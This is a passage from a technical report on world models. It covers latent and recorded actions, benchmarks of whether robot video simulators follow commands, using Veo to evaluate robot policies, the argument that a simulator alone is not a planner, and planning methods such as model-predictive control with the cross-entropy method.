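With eight codes, the encoder can pass on at most three bits of information about each new frame. To keep the prediction error low, it has to use them for the most important changes that can't be predicted from past frames. In a platform game, those are largely the results of the player's actions.

At the same time, the researchers trained the main model, which predicts the next frame from the past frames and the codes. After training, they discarded the encoder and decoder and kept only the list of codes. The user supplies a starting image and picks a code, numbered 0 to 7, the model generates a frame, and the user picks again. Nobody knows beforehand what each code does, and Bruce and colleagues compare finding out to learning the buttons on a new controller. They found that a code kept its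 meaning from one starting image to another. A second model, trained on videos of robot arms, learned codes that correspond to moving down, up and left.

To measure how much control the codes give, the researchers generated each clip twice, once with codes inferred from a real clip and once with random codes, and compared the fourth frame of each version with the real one. The frame generated with inferred codes was closer by 1.9 decibels for games and 2.1 for robots, on a standard scale of pixel accuracy. This shows only that the codes affect the picture, but another experiment gives better evidence that they correspond to real actions. Bruce and colleagues used the latent action model to label videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in the training data, and trained a policy to choose the code for each of the expert's moves. They needed only 200 examples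 with the expert's real actions to translate codes into button presses. The policy scored as well as one trained directly on the recorded actions.

Platform games are a favourable case, however, because little else on the screen moves unpredictably. The encoder works from the next frame, so its code describes a change, whatever caused it. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simplified version in which every network is linear and the next observation is

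$$o' = o + q + \epsilon$$

where $q$ is the change due to the agent's action and $\epsilon$ is everything else, including what other agents do. They proved that, if neither $q$ nor $\epsilon$ correlates with the current observation, training such a model amounts to principal component analysis of $q+\epsilon$. In other words, the codes capture the directions in which the sum varies most, regardless of which part the variation comes from. If another character moves around more than the player does, the codes will describe the other character. In the braking example, a collision might be the biggest change in the whole video, and one of the codes could then come to mean "crash", which isn't something a driver can simply select.

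Zhang and colleagues also found that the codes capture the agent's actions less well when those actions correlate with what the agent observes. The decoder can then predict part of an action's effect from the current frame, so the code needs to convey less of it. More random behaviour in the training videos therefore produces better controls and, for a different reason, also reduces confounding.

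Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, demonstrated the leak in a working model called LAPA. They used pairs of videos in which different-looking robots made the same motion. They inferred a code from the current frame of one video and the next frame of the other, then gave the decoder that code and the current frame of the first. The decoder produced something resembling the second robot, whereas a code containing only the motion would have led it to produce the first robot in its new position. Compared with normal use, accuracy fell by 7.3 decibels when measured against the first robot's next frame but by only 1.9 when measured against the second's, so the code must have contained part of the next frame's appearance. Lee and colleagues also proved, for the linear case, that adding a small number of real action labels makes the codes depend less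 on the background, which helps explain why researchers who use such labels get better results.

### Recorded actions

Developers can instead log the real controls. This is easy for games but slow for robots, because a person usually has to operate the robot for every hour of data. As a compromise, developers often train a model on ordinary video first, then on recordings that include actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that this may reduce how much labelled data they need.

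Even with a log, researchers must choose what to count as the action. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering*, distinguish the command sent to a robot, the motion its controller would produce if the robot touched nothing, and the actual motion. Suppose the command is to move the gripper forward ten centimetres, but a heavy box stops it after four. A model that receives the four-centimetre motion as its "action" already has part of the outcome it is meant to predict. A planner couldn't supply that figure, because it doesn't exist until the robot has acted. Latent actions have this flaw to a greater degree, because the encoder always infers them from the result.

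Users can also steer a generator by typing a prompt, but a prompt that describes an event differs from an action, which specifies what an agent does and leaves the result open. "The car stops just in time" specifies the result, and a generator that follows the prompt will show the car stopping whether or not braking would have been enough. The event may also be one the agent can't cause, such as the weather changes that users can type into Genie 3. *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, presents these prompts as a way to "model counterfactuals". That is reasonable for questions like "what if it rained?", but a robot deciding what to do next can't choose to make it rain. A prompt about something the agent can do, such as "the driver brakes", runs into the confounding problem again, because most videos with that caption will show a driver who had a reason to brake.

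### Do robot simulators follow the actions they receive?

A direct test is to give a model and a trusted reference the same starting point and actions, then compare the results. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, using RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, as the reference. Their benchmark, WorldEcho, has 1,750 test cases from 50 tasks. Each case consists of camera images, an instruction and a sequence of numerical commands. RoboTwin carries out the same commands, even when the robot fails at the task.

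The commands fall into five categories: commands from expert demonstrations of the task, expert commands transferred to a different starting state, expert commands with small changes, commands chosen by a learned policy, and samples from the whole range of feasible movements. The last four categories matter because a planner, or a policy that is still learning, will try things an expert wouldn't.

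To score a generated video, a program first checks that the picture is sharp enough, the motion is smooth, the robot's grippers are visible and no arm is broken or vanishes. Videos that fail these checks receive a fixed penalty. For the rest, an inverse dynamics model estimates the position and rotation of each gripper in every frame, with an average error of 3.3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees on the reference videos. The video's path error is the average difference between the estimated path and the reference path, after allowing for differences in timing and converting rotation into an equivalent distance. Chen and colleagues compared the path errors with human ratings of 40 clips and found a strong rank correlation (0.83 in absolute value), so the measure tracks what people regard as following the action.

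The researchers tested six world models that they had trained further on expert demonstrations. All six did worse on the other kinds of command. The error, penalties included, rose by the equivalent of 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres, and the path error alone by 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres. The share of unusable videos went up by 3 to 7 percentage points. When the researchers trained the same models on a broader mix that included non-expert commands, every one of them improved:

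| Model | Error after training on expert commands (cm) | Error after training on broader commands (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| CtrlWorld | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| LingBotVA | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Motus | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Cosmos 3 (Nano) | 9.9 | 8.0 |

Cosmos 3 comes last here, even though a larger model from the same family has some of the best Physics-IQ scores. The two versions differ too much for a firm conclusion, but one model's good score at continuing videos evidently doesn't guarantee that a related model will follow commands.

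Some failures were obvious, such as an arm dissolving, but the more troublesome ones looked fine. In one case, a policy's commands failed to pick up a cup in the simulator, while a world model given the same commands showed the robot lifting the cup and pouring out its contents. Chen and colleagues regard this as consistent with a bias towards successful expert behaviour. If nearly every gripper that closes near a cup in the training data ends up holding it, a model can predict well without accounting for whether a particular gripper is in the right place. Such errors can make a policy much worse when it learns from a model's rollouts. When the researchers tried to reproduce an existing training method, success at turning a QR code fell from 59% to 46% and then to 14% over two rounds.

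In the braking example, the recordings lacked the crucial fact, and no amount of similar data could replace it. Here the cup's position may be visible, but the training data contain too few examples of things going wrong. More varied data can correct that, as the table shows. Simulated trials are especially useful because researchers can reset the scene exactly and impose a different action, which makes the trials similar to the coin toss among drivers.

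### Repairs

Chen and colleagues built on this in WorldSync, their own model. They trained it on pairs of trials that start identically and continue with different commands, $A$ and $B$. The model receives the same noise for both, so its predictions can differ only because of the commands. Training pushes this difference to match the true one:

$$\left\lVert (v^A_\theta - v^B_\theta) - (x^B_0 - x^A_0)\right\rVert^2$$

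Here $x_0^A$ and $x_0^B$ are the compressed versions of the two real videos, and $v_\theta$ is the model's output. The order is reversed because the output points from the clean video towards the noise. This is about the most direct way to teach a model the effect of an action. A second addition trains the model so that its internal features predict how the grippers will move.

On a set of ten tasks, broader data reduced the error from 3.5 to 2.6 centimetres, and the two additions reduced it to 1.9. On the full benchmark, WorldSync had only a slight advantage over other models. Its error was 2.3 centimetres, compared with 2.4 for DreamDojo trained on the same broad data. Cosmos-Predict2.5 had a lower path error but produced more unusable videos. Results on this test seem to depend mostly on the starting model and the range of actions in its training data.

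*ActTrail* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) first predicts how a dense grid of points in the initial image will move, given the commands, and then uses these tracks to guide DreamDojo as it generates the video. On BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings, the average error in how far points had moved from their starting positions was 42% lower than DreamDojo's, but only 20% lower than that of Vid2World, the best of the other models. The "actions" in this test were reconstructed from the robot's recorded positions, so they described the motion that took place rather than the commands. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with real commands, the improvement over DreamDojo was below 1%, and the error at the final frame was slightly larger than DreamDojo's.

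Tian and colleagues also had two different action sequences carried out from each of 70 starting states, then checked whether a model's prediction for one sequence looked more like that sequence's real result or the other's. ActTrail and DreamDojo both got 93% right, and Vid2World got 94%. All the models could tell the two apart, but ActTrail better predicted the size and location of the difference. Its average error for the gripper's final position was 13% smaller than DreamDojo's. The practical benefit was clearest in 52 recorded trials with a real robot handling laboratory tubes and pipette tips. People who watched the predicted videos correctly judged success or failure in 49 trials (94.2%) with ActTrail and 43 (82.7%) with DreamDojo.

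Kim and colleagues calculate how the robot would move if it touched nothing and give the model a rendered video of that motion, so the model only has to predict how the surroundings respond. An automatic judge then guessed from each generated video whether the robot had succeeded. It was right 75.0% of the time for one set of simulated tasks and 66.0% for another, compared with 70.6% and 49.0% for videos from a model that received the same motion as numbers. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The effects of contact therefore remain hard to predict even when the model doesn't have to work out where the arm will go.

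### Testing robot policies inside Veo

Errors like these may matter less when the aim is to find which of several policies is best overall. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with Veo 2, the company's text-to-video generator, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They trained it further on robot recordings so that it could generate views from four cameras to match a given sequence of future robot poses. A policy used the generated images to choose its next movements, the model generated the resulting views, and the loop continued for eight seconds. Human evaluators then marked the attempt as a success or a failure.

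The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a chocolate-coloured bar into a lunch bag, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Across all their experiments, they ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately, and simulated and real success rates had a strong linear correlation. But the simulated rates were lower than the real ones, so no one could have told from the simulation alone whether a policy was good enough to deploy.

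Next, the researchers changed the scenes by using an image editor on the first frame. They added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and then rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world for comparison. To measure how well the simulator ordered the results, they used the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert\;\mathbb{1}\!\left[(\hat R_i<\hat R_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\right]$$

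$R_i$ is the real success rate in condition $i$ and $\hat R_i$ is the simulated one. For each condition, the formula looks at the pairs that the simulator put in the wrong order and finds the largest difference in real success rate, then averages these differences over all conditions. A perfect ordering scores 0. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the score was 0.06, so the mistakes in ordering involved small differences. The simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would matter least and unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.86, though it is based on only a handful of conditions.

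The simulator was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, partly because all the policies did badly. Its main weakness was simulating contact, particularly with small objects. In one published example, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The simulator also revealed some dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, a policy moved the gripper into contact with a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both behaviours with real props. But these are selected examples, and the team doesn't report how many simulated dangers were false alarms.

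Later papers report stronger results on ranking policies. In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with a vision-language model that follows a scoring guide. Over 4,188 rollouts, the model's scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-world trials. *WorldGym* also reports a high correlation between simulated and real success rates.

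A correlation can be this high even if a simulator consistently underestimates success, and averaging over hundreds of rollouts cancels out many individual mistakes. A planner has neither advantage when comparing two ways to grasp a particular cup. If the simulator shows the bad grasp succeeding, as in Chen and colleagues' example, the planner may well choose it.

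## What does a simulator lack that a planner has?

Even if a simulator correctly predicted the result of every possible grasp, a robot would still need a reason to prefer the grasp that lifts the cup to the one that knocks it over, and the predictions don't supply one. This difference between predicting and choosing appears in one of the earliest descriptions of what researchers now call a world model.

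### Craik's small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the British psychologist Craik hypothesized that thought works by imitating events. A person translates a process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and then translates the result back, for example by building a bridge to a design. Craik pointed out that some machines do much the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, combines oscillations of several frequencies into one that closely follows the height of the tide at a given place. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but Craik considers it a model because it works like the tide in the respects that matter. A video generator's output, by contrast, can look like a process even when the generator doesn't work like that process.

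Writers on world models still cite Craik's remark that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them," and react to situations before they arise.

Besides a model, a planner needs a way to come up with alternative actions and a standard for judging which is best. A tide predictor has neither. A captain who needs deep water to cross a sandbar and a cockle picker who needs bare sand can use the same tide table, but they will go out at different hours.

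### Planning, reflexes and pictures of plans

Planning therefore has three parts: predictions of what the available actions would lead to, an objective that ranks those outcomes, and a selection that depends on both. In its simplest form, a planner selects

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A}\;\sum_y p(y\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))\,U(y)$$

where $A$ is the set of actions under consideration, $h$ is the history so far, $y$ is a possible outcome and $U(y)$ is how good that outcome is. The simulator's contribution is $p$, the probability of each outcome if the agent takes the action. Real planners rarely find the exact maximum. Search algorithms differ in which actions they try and how many, but they all need something like $U$ to compare the results.

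A reflex is different because it involves no prediction. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before thinking about what would happen otherwise. Many robot policies similarly turn a camera image directly into a movement. A reflex can still serve a purpose well, since evolution or training may have kept the responses that turned out best. Engineers can even train a policy on a simulator's rollouts, but if the finished policy acts without consulting predictions, it is still a reflex, and the planning took place during training.

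Depicting a plan isn't planning either. If a user asks a video generator for burglars preparing a break-in, it may show them marking entrances on a map. The generator includes the marks because they are likely in such footage, and the video is no worse if the marked route leads into a wall. Similarly, a written list of steps may look the same whether the writer chose each step for its expected result or copied the list from a similar one.

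### One simulator and three people with a cup

The argument that a simulator alone is not a planner has three premises and a conclusion in two steps:

1. A planner selects actions because of their predicted consequences for an objective.
2. A simulator takes a history and an action and returns a prediction of what follows.
3. The same predictions can favour opposite actions, depending on the objective.
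4. So a simulator's predictions don't determine which action to select.
5. Therefore, a simulator alone is not a planner.

A small example is enough to show that the same predictions can favour opposite actions. A cup stands on a table. According to a simulator, pushing it left breaks it with probability 0.9 and pushing it right breaks it with probability 0.1. One person wants the cup whole, so a whole cup counts as 1 and a broken one as 0. Another wants it broken, and a third has no preference. The formula above gives:

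| Objective | Value of pushing left | Value of pushing right | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup whole | 0.1 | 0.9 | Right |
| Cup broken | 0.9 | 0.1 | Left |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | None |

All three people use the same simulator and could agree that it is perfectly accurate. The person with no preference could choose an action by tossing a coin or always taking the first option on the list, but that choice would not depend on the simulator's predictions.

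A planner often needs to know how much someone values each outcome, not only which one they prefer. Suppose the first person also needs the space on the right for a laptop, and keeping it clear is worth $v$ on the same scale. Pushing left is now worth $0.1+v$, so it is the better choice when $v$ exceeds 0.8. A simulator could not learn $v$ from any amount of footage of falling cups.

A simulator does have a training objective, which is to minimize the error between its predictions and what happened. If 90% of left pushes in the training data break the cup, the best prediction is a 0.9 probability of breaking, whether or not anyone wants it to break. The training program used the error to select the network's weights, not to select a push.

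A generator without an action input also has to predict what the people in its videos will do. Most people filmed near a cup try not to break it, so the generator will probably show the cup moving right. A user who wants the cup whole could mistake this for advice, but it reflects the preferences of the people in the footage, and it would be the same if the user wanted the cup broken and hadn't said so. It is harder to say whether a generator plans when the user does state a goal, because the request then contains an objective.

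This argument describes a simulator only by its inputs and outputs, so it leaves open how a trained network gets from one to the other. To predict footage of a chess match accurately, for instance, a network would have to come up with good moves for both players, and it might do so by comparing where different moves lead. The cup example therefore shows that simulating does not by definition amount to planning, but it doesn't rule out that some simulators plan. Finding out whether one does requires evidence about what goes on inside the network.

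### Renderers, simulators and planners

Part of the confusion comes from the term "world model". According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, people use it for predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

In the influential essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, June 2026), Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-founder of the company, classifies models by which part of the loop between an agent and its environment they output. A renderer outputs observations, as pixels for people to look at. A simulator outputs the state of the world, accurately enough for a computer program to calculate with it. A planner receives an observation and a goal and outputs an action.

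Li uses "simulator" more narrowly than this report has so far. For Li, Genie 3 is a renderer even though it responds to the user's actions, because it produces what a viewer would see and carries no explicit three-dimensional structure. In the more common usage it is an action-conditioned simulator, but it is not a planner in either usage. Li's narrower sense is useful in practice because buildings that look flawless from a drone may fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. It also suits World Labs, whose product Marble generates 3D scenes that include collision meshes for a physics engine, and Li presents simulation as the most consequential of the three functions.

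Li's definition of a planner is looser than the one above, because it includes a goal but doesn't require any prediction. Li lists vision-language-action models as attempts at planners. These models take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Li's category covers such a model whether it chooses a movement because of where it would lead or because it learned from demonstrations that the movement usually follows that image and instruction.

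*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, distinguishes world models from planners by what each does. The survey calls a world model descriptive because it approximates how an environment changes, and a planner normative because it chooses actions to optimize an objective. "Normative" has no moral meaning here, so a planner that aims to break a cup is also normative. The planner uses the world model to predict what would happen if it took an action.

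Chu and colleagues' conditions for a simulator fit this division. Its rollouts must stay usable over many steps, respond sensibly to changes in the actions, and obey the laws of its domain. A tester could check all of this without knowing anyone's goals. Chu and colleagues therefore accept that a weather emulator or a video generator can be a full simulator without containing a planner.

They also argue that engineers need to keep the roles apart to tell where a failure came from. Suppose a robot pushes the cup to the left and breaks it. The simulator may have put the risk of breakage at 0.1 when it was 0.9. Or the prediction may have been right, but the objective rewarded clearing the table quickly and gave the cup no weight. Or the search may never have tried pushing the cup to the right. Training the simulator on more video would help only if the prediction was wrong.

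In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that Li's division of models by their output leaves out the internal representation that produces the output. One network could produce pixels, a description of the state or a proposed action, depending on what the user asks for. The team's example is NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, which generates video and sound in one mode, predicts the results of given actions in another, and in a third predicts actions together with what the robot should see as it carries them out. It makes little sense to ask whether Cosmos 3 is a simulator or a planner if the answer depends on the mode.

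Li would probably accept much of this. In the same essay, Li describes the three categories as projections of "a single underlying understanding" and argues that a model that truly understands how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw the cup from any angle, predict what a push would do and plan how a hand could pick it up. The Shanghai team also calls the two classifications complementary.

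Simulating and planning still differ, though the objection is a good reason not to sort whole models into categories. A model can use the knowledge that a cup will slide when pushed to draw, predict or plan. But whether anyone wants the cup to slide has to be learned from the user's instruction, a reward, or demonstrations by people who had a goal. The Shanghai team's definition of a planner, which is stricter than Li's, reflects this by requiring a model that evaluates possible futures and selects actions "according to a task objective". The team classifies GraphCast, which forecasts the weather by repeatedly advancing hundreds of atmospheric variables, as a scientific simulator rather than what it calls an agentic world model, because GraphCast doesn't select any interventions.

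### What a capable agent must have learned

Planning depends on simulation much more than simulation depends on planning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't be good at a wide range of multi-step goals without having learned how its environment works. The result contradicts a long-standing hope in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one.

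The theorem covers agents that choose an action based on a goal and the history. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and it can offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, $n$, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent can be imperfect, with a failure rate $\delta$, if its chance of success on every goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

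Given such an agent, an experimenter can work out the probability $P$ that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$\lvert\hat P-P\rvert\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An experimenter can estimate the probability of an outcome by giving an agent goals and watching what it does first, without access to its internals. The method works because an either-or goal forces the agent to bet on which outcome is more likely. Suppose the experimenter puts a new cup on the table after every push. The agent's goal is either to press a green button and then break at most $k$ cups in 100 left pushes, or to press a red button and then break more than $k$. It can't change the chance that a left push breaks a cup, so its only decision is which button to press. If the chance is 0.9, a perfect agent presses red when $k$ is 80,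 because more than 80 breakages are almost certain, and green when $k$ is 95. The experimenter can infer from the switch at $k=90$ that the probability is about 0.9.

A less reliable agent may switch in the wrong place, so the bound widens as $\delta$ grows. For $P=0.9$ and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.042 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one with a failure rate of one half. Longer goals tighten the bound. At depth 10,001, the error is at most about 0.013 even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

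The bound is much weaker for rare events. If $P$ is 0.001, the error for a perfect agent at depth 101 is at most 0.0045, a limit more than four times the probability itself. A very competent agent can therefore still model unlikely accidents poorly.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

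The proof assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other and observes the full state. It also assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random. A robot with a camera doesn't meet these assumptions because it sees only part of its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half in the random case. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomizing, although its choices reveal the probabilities less precisely. The paper also shows that the agent can be less general than the original theorem assumed.

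Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent's goals all have to come true immediately after its first action, even perfect behavior reveals no useful limits on the probabilities. For example, if an agent that wants the cup broken at once pushes left, an observer learns only that a left push is more likely to break it than a right push. The probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.002 and 0.001. The either-or goal reveals more because it depends on how the number of breakages compares with a threshold that the experimenter chose.

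The theorem does not imply the converse, that any system containing a world model is a general agent. A complete table of transition probabilities would be a perfect world model under Richens and colleagues' definition, yet it contains no goal and selects no actions. They describe their result as completing a set of three problems. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from an environment and a policy, and their own method derives the environment from a policy and a goal. A simulator supplies only the environment, which is compatible with many different pairs of goal and policy.

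Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't even show that a capable agent plans. They proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to choose its actions. An agent could instead look up its actions in an enormous table that lists a good action for every history and every goal. It would satisfy the theorem, and an experimenter could recover the probabilities from its choices, but it would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent with an accurate model of its environment might still fail because it makes mistakes in planning.

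Still, the missing parts, an objective and a way of selecting actions, may be easy to add. An accurate world model is enough in principle to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. This supports the usual view that adding these parts turns a simulator into a planner. In practice, the calculation may be long and the simulator may be wrong.

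### Gemini writes and Genie renders

A Google DeepMind demonstration seems to combine planning and simulation. According to the *Genie 4* page, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan with several steps for a robotics task. Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders the simulation, which shows a robot carrying them out.

Gemini has the task as its objective and chooses the steps. If it chooses them because of what it expects them to achieve, it is planning, using its own predictions. Genie 4 draws what the captions describe. Google DeepMind describes information passing from Gemini to Genie but doesn't mention any coming back. If none does, Genie's predictions follow from the plan without influencing it, so replacing Genie with a worse video generator, or removing it, would leave the plan unchanged.

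The video is also weak evidence that the plan would work. A caption such as "the robot picks up the tube" specifies the result, as does the prompt about the car that stops just in time, so Genie may show the robot succeeding even if a real gripper couldn't hold the tube.

In the earlier demonstration with the agent SIMA, Genie 3 received actions instead of captions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter compare it in this role to "any other environment". The comparison is accurate because SIMA acted in the generated world but didn't use Genie 3 to find out what an action would do before committing to it.

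Whether "Genie 4" plans also depends on whether the name covers the whole product or only the video generator. According to Google DeepMind, the Gemini models that interpret users' prompts also "make dynamic plans within changing worlds". If a user asks for a complicated event, a Gemini model may well work out a sequence that leads up to it. The definition doesn't require one network to do everything, so the whole product could then count as a planner, with the user's request as its objective, even if the video generator only follows instructions.

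A small change would make Genie 4 part of the robot's planning. Gemini could propose two sequences of movements, have Genie render both, and choose the one in which the tube ends up in the rack. Genie would still render video as before, but its output could now affect which movements Gemini chooses.

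## How is a simulator combined with search or control?

Gemini could do a very small search with Genie 4 by choosing between two rendered sequences of movements. Robots that plan with world models may compare thousands of simulated sequences before each movement. Developers can also train a policy inside the simulator beforehand, so that it can later act without comparing sequences.

### One decision, step by step

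To choose a movement by search, the program proposes action sequences, simulates each one and scores the predicted results against the objective. It usually repeats this several times, proposing sequences close to the ones that scored best. The robot then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the actual result and searches again from that observation. Engineers call this closed-loop method model-predictive control.

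A common way to refine the proposals is the cross-entropy method. Suppose a cart stands at 0 on a track and has to reach 10 in two moves. The simulator simply adds the moves together, and the program begins with four random candidates:

| Candidate moves | Cart ends at | Distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 7 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 2 |
| (6, 5) | 11 | 1 |
| (9, 6) | 15 | 5 |

The program keeps the best two, (4, 4) and (6, 5), and averages them. The result is (5, 4.5), which ends at 9.5 and so beats all four originals. For the next round, the program draws new candidates from a normal distribution around this average. If $E$ is the set of the $K$ best candidates, the new mean and variance for each move are

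$$\mu=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a\in E}a,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a\in E}(a-\mu)^2$$

Here the standard deviation is 1 for the first move and 0.5 for the second. Both tend to shrink from round to round, which narrows the search.

If the program stops after one round, the cart moves 5 and plans again. Suppose its wheels slip and it only reaches 4. The second move of the old plan would take it to 8.5, but a new search from 4 can find that the cart needs to move 6. Replanning corrects the error even though the simulator didn't predict the slip.

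If one good candidate passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, averaging them may produce a path that hits it. Other search methods build a tree of possible futures, extending promising branches instead of averaging whole sequences. In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026), two such planners succeeded more often than the cross-entropy method and took about a sixth of the time on tasks like Push-T, in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into position.

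### From pushing objects to picking them up

Robots were planning with predicted video ten years ago. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) trained a network on recordings of 50,000 pushes by ten robot arms moving objects around in bins. The arms moved at random, so the recordings were free of the confounding found in footage of people who act for a reason. The network learned to predict how each part of the picture would move in response to a series of commands.

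A user set the goal by marking a point on an object and the place where that point should move. The program scored each candidate by the predicted probability that the point would end up there. It began with four rounds of 40 candidates, keeping the ten best each time. After that, a single round of 20 was enough, and the robot received new commands about every 200 milliseconds.

On ten pushing tasks, the marked points started an average of 5.1 pixels from their goals and ended 2.5 pixels away, in images 64 pixels wide. The best alternative, which moved the gripper toward the goal and corrected its course along the way, left them 3.2 pixels away. The objective caused one kind of failure. When the arm moved in front of an object, the marked point ended up on the arm, and the planner then brought the arm to the goal instead of the object.

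*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied a similar loop to grasping and placing. Like the earlier V-JEPA, this Meta model predicts an abstract description of a scene instead of its pixels. The researchers kept its video encoder fixed and trained a new predictor, $P$, on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The objective is a photograph of the desired result, and the planner looks for

$$a^*_{1:T}=\arg\min_{a_{1:T}}\;\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s,z)-z_g\rVert_1$$

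where $z$ describes the current camera image, $s$ is the position of the gripper, and $z_g$ describes the photograph. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. It looked only one movement ahead and took 16 seconds per movement.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy that had learned from demonstrations to turn images directly into movements:

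| Task | Octo, acting directly | V-JEPA 2, planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Octo is a different model with different training, so planning may not explain the whole difference. The planner was also sensitive to camera position, and the researchers tried several positions before settling on one.

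In one of the labs, the researchers also planned with an action-conditioned version of Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA. With it, the robot reached target positions in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object. Choosing one movement took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates as in the V-JEPA 2 search. Each rollout took about 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.002 for V-JEPA 2. The smaller search may explain part of the difference in success, but a search of the same size was hardly practical, since a full pick-and-place attempt would already take more than an hour.

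### When the goal is several steps away

For pick-and-place tasks, people gave V-JEPA 2's planner three photographs as subgoals, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The program switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. Without such subgoals, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead easily gets stuck. For example, to put a cup in a bowl, the arm must first fetch the cup, but useful first moves score badly if they make the scene look less like the final photograph, as they can.

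In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tried using only the final photograph. They built predictors of the same kind with up to 8 billion adjustable weights and trained them on 6,692 hours of robot recordings with actions. In a simulated task where the arm had to get around a kitchen appliance, smaller models often beat larger ones. Larger models did better only after the researchers changed the last phase of training, using sharper images and rollouts of ten steps instead of two.

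With a real arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and picked and placed it in 27%. Planning several steps took several seconds on a cluster of graphics processors. On the same tasks, π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions without searching, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% of trials. Acting directly therefore worked better than planning only on picking and placing, the hardest of the three tasks. The comparison is loose because one system received a picture and the other a sentence. Zholus and colleagues also suspect that π0.5 had seen the verb "lift" too rarely in training.

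*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) provides the clearest comparison so far, using a video generator to supply the subgoals. The researchers fine-tuned Wan2.1 on 40 demonstrations of four tasks, such as putting a cup into a bowl. Given the current scene and an instruction, Wan2.1 generates a video of the task, and the program takes six frames from the video as successive subgoals. A separate world model predicts where candidate movements would lead, and the cross-entropy method searches for those that bring the scene closest to the next subgoal. The search starts from movements generated by π0, an earlier relative of π0.5 that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, rather than from random movements.

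Each version of the system had 20 trials per task on a real robot. The full system succeeded in 55 of 80 trials (68.8%), while π0 alone succeeded in 11 (13.8%). Planning towards the generated subgoals without π0's suggestions succeeded in 44 trials, and planning directly towards a photograph of the finished task never succeeded.

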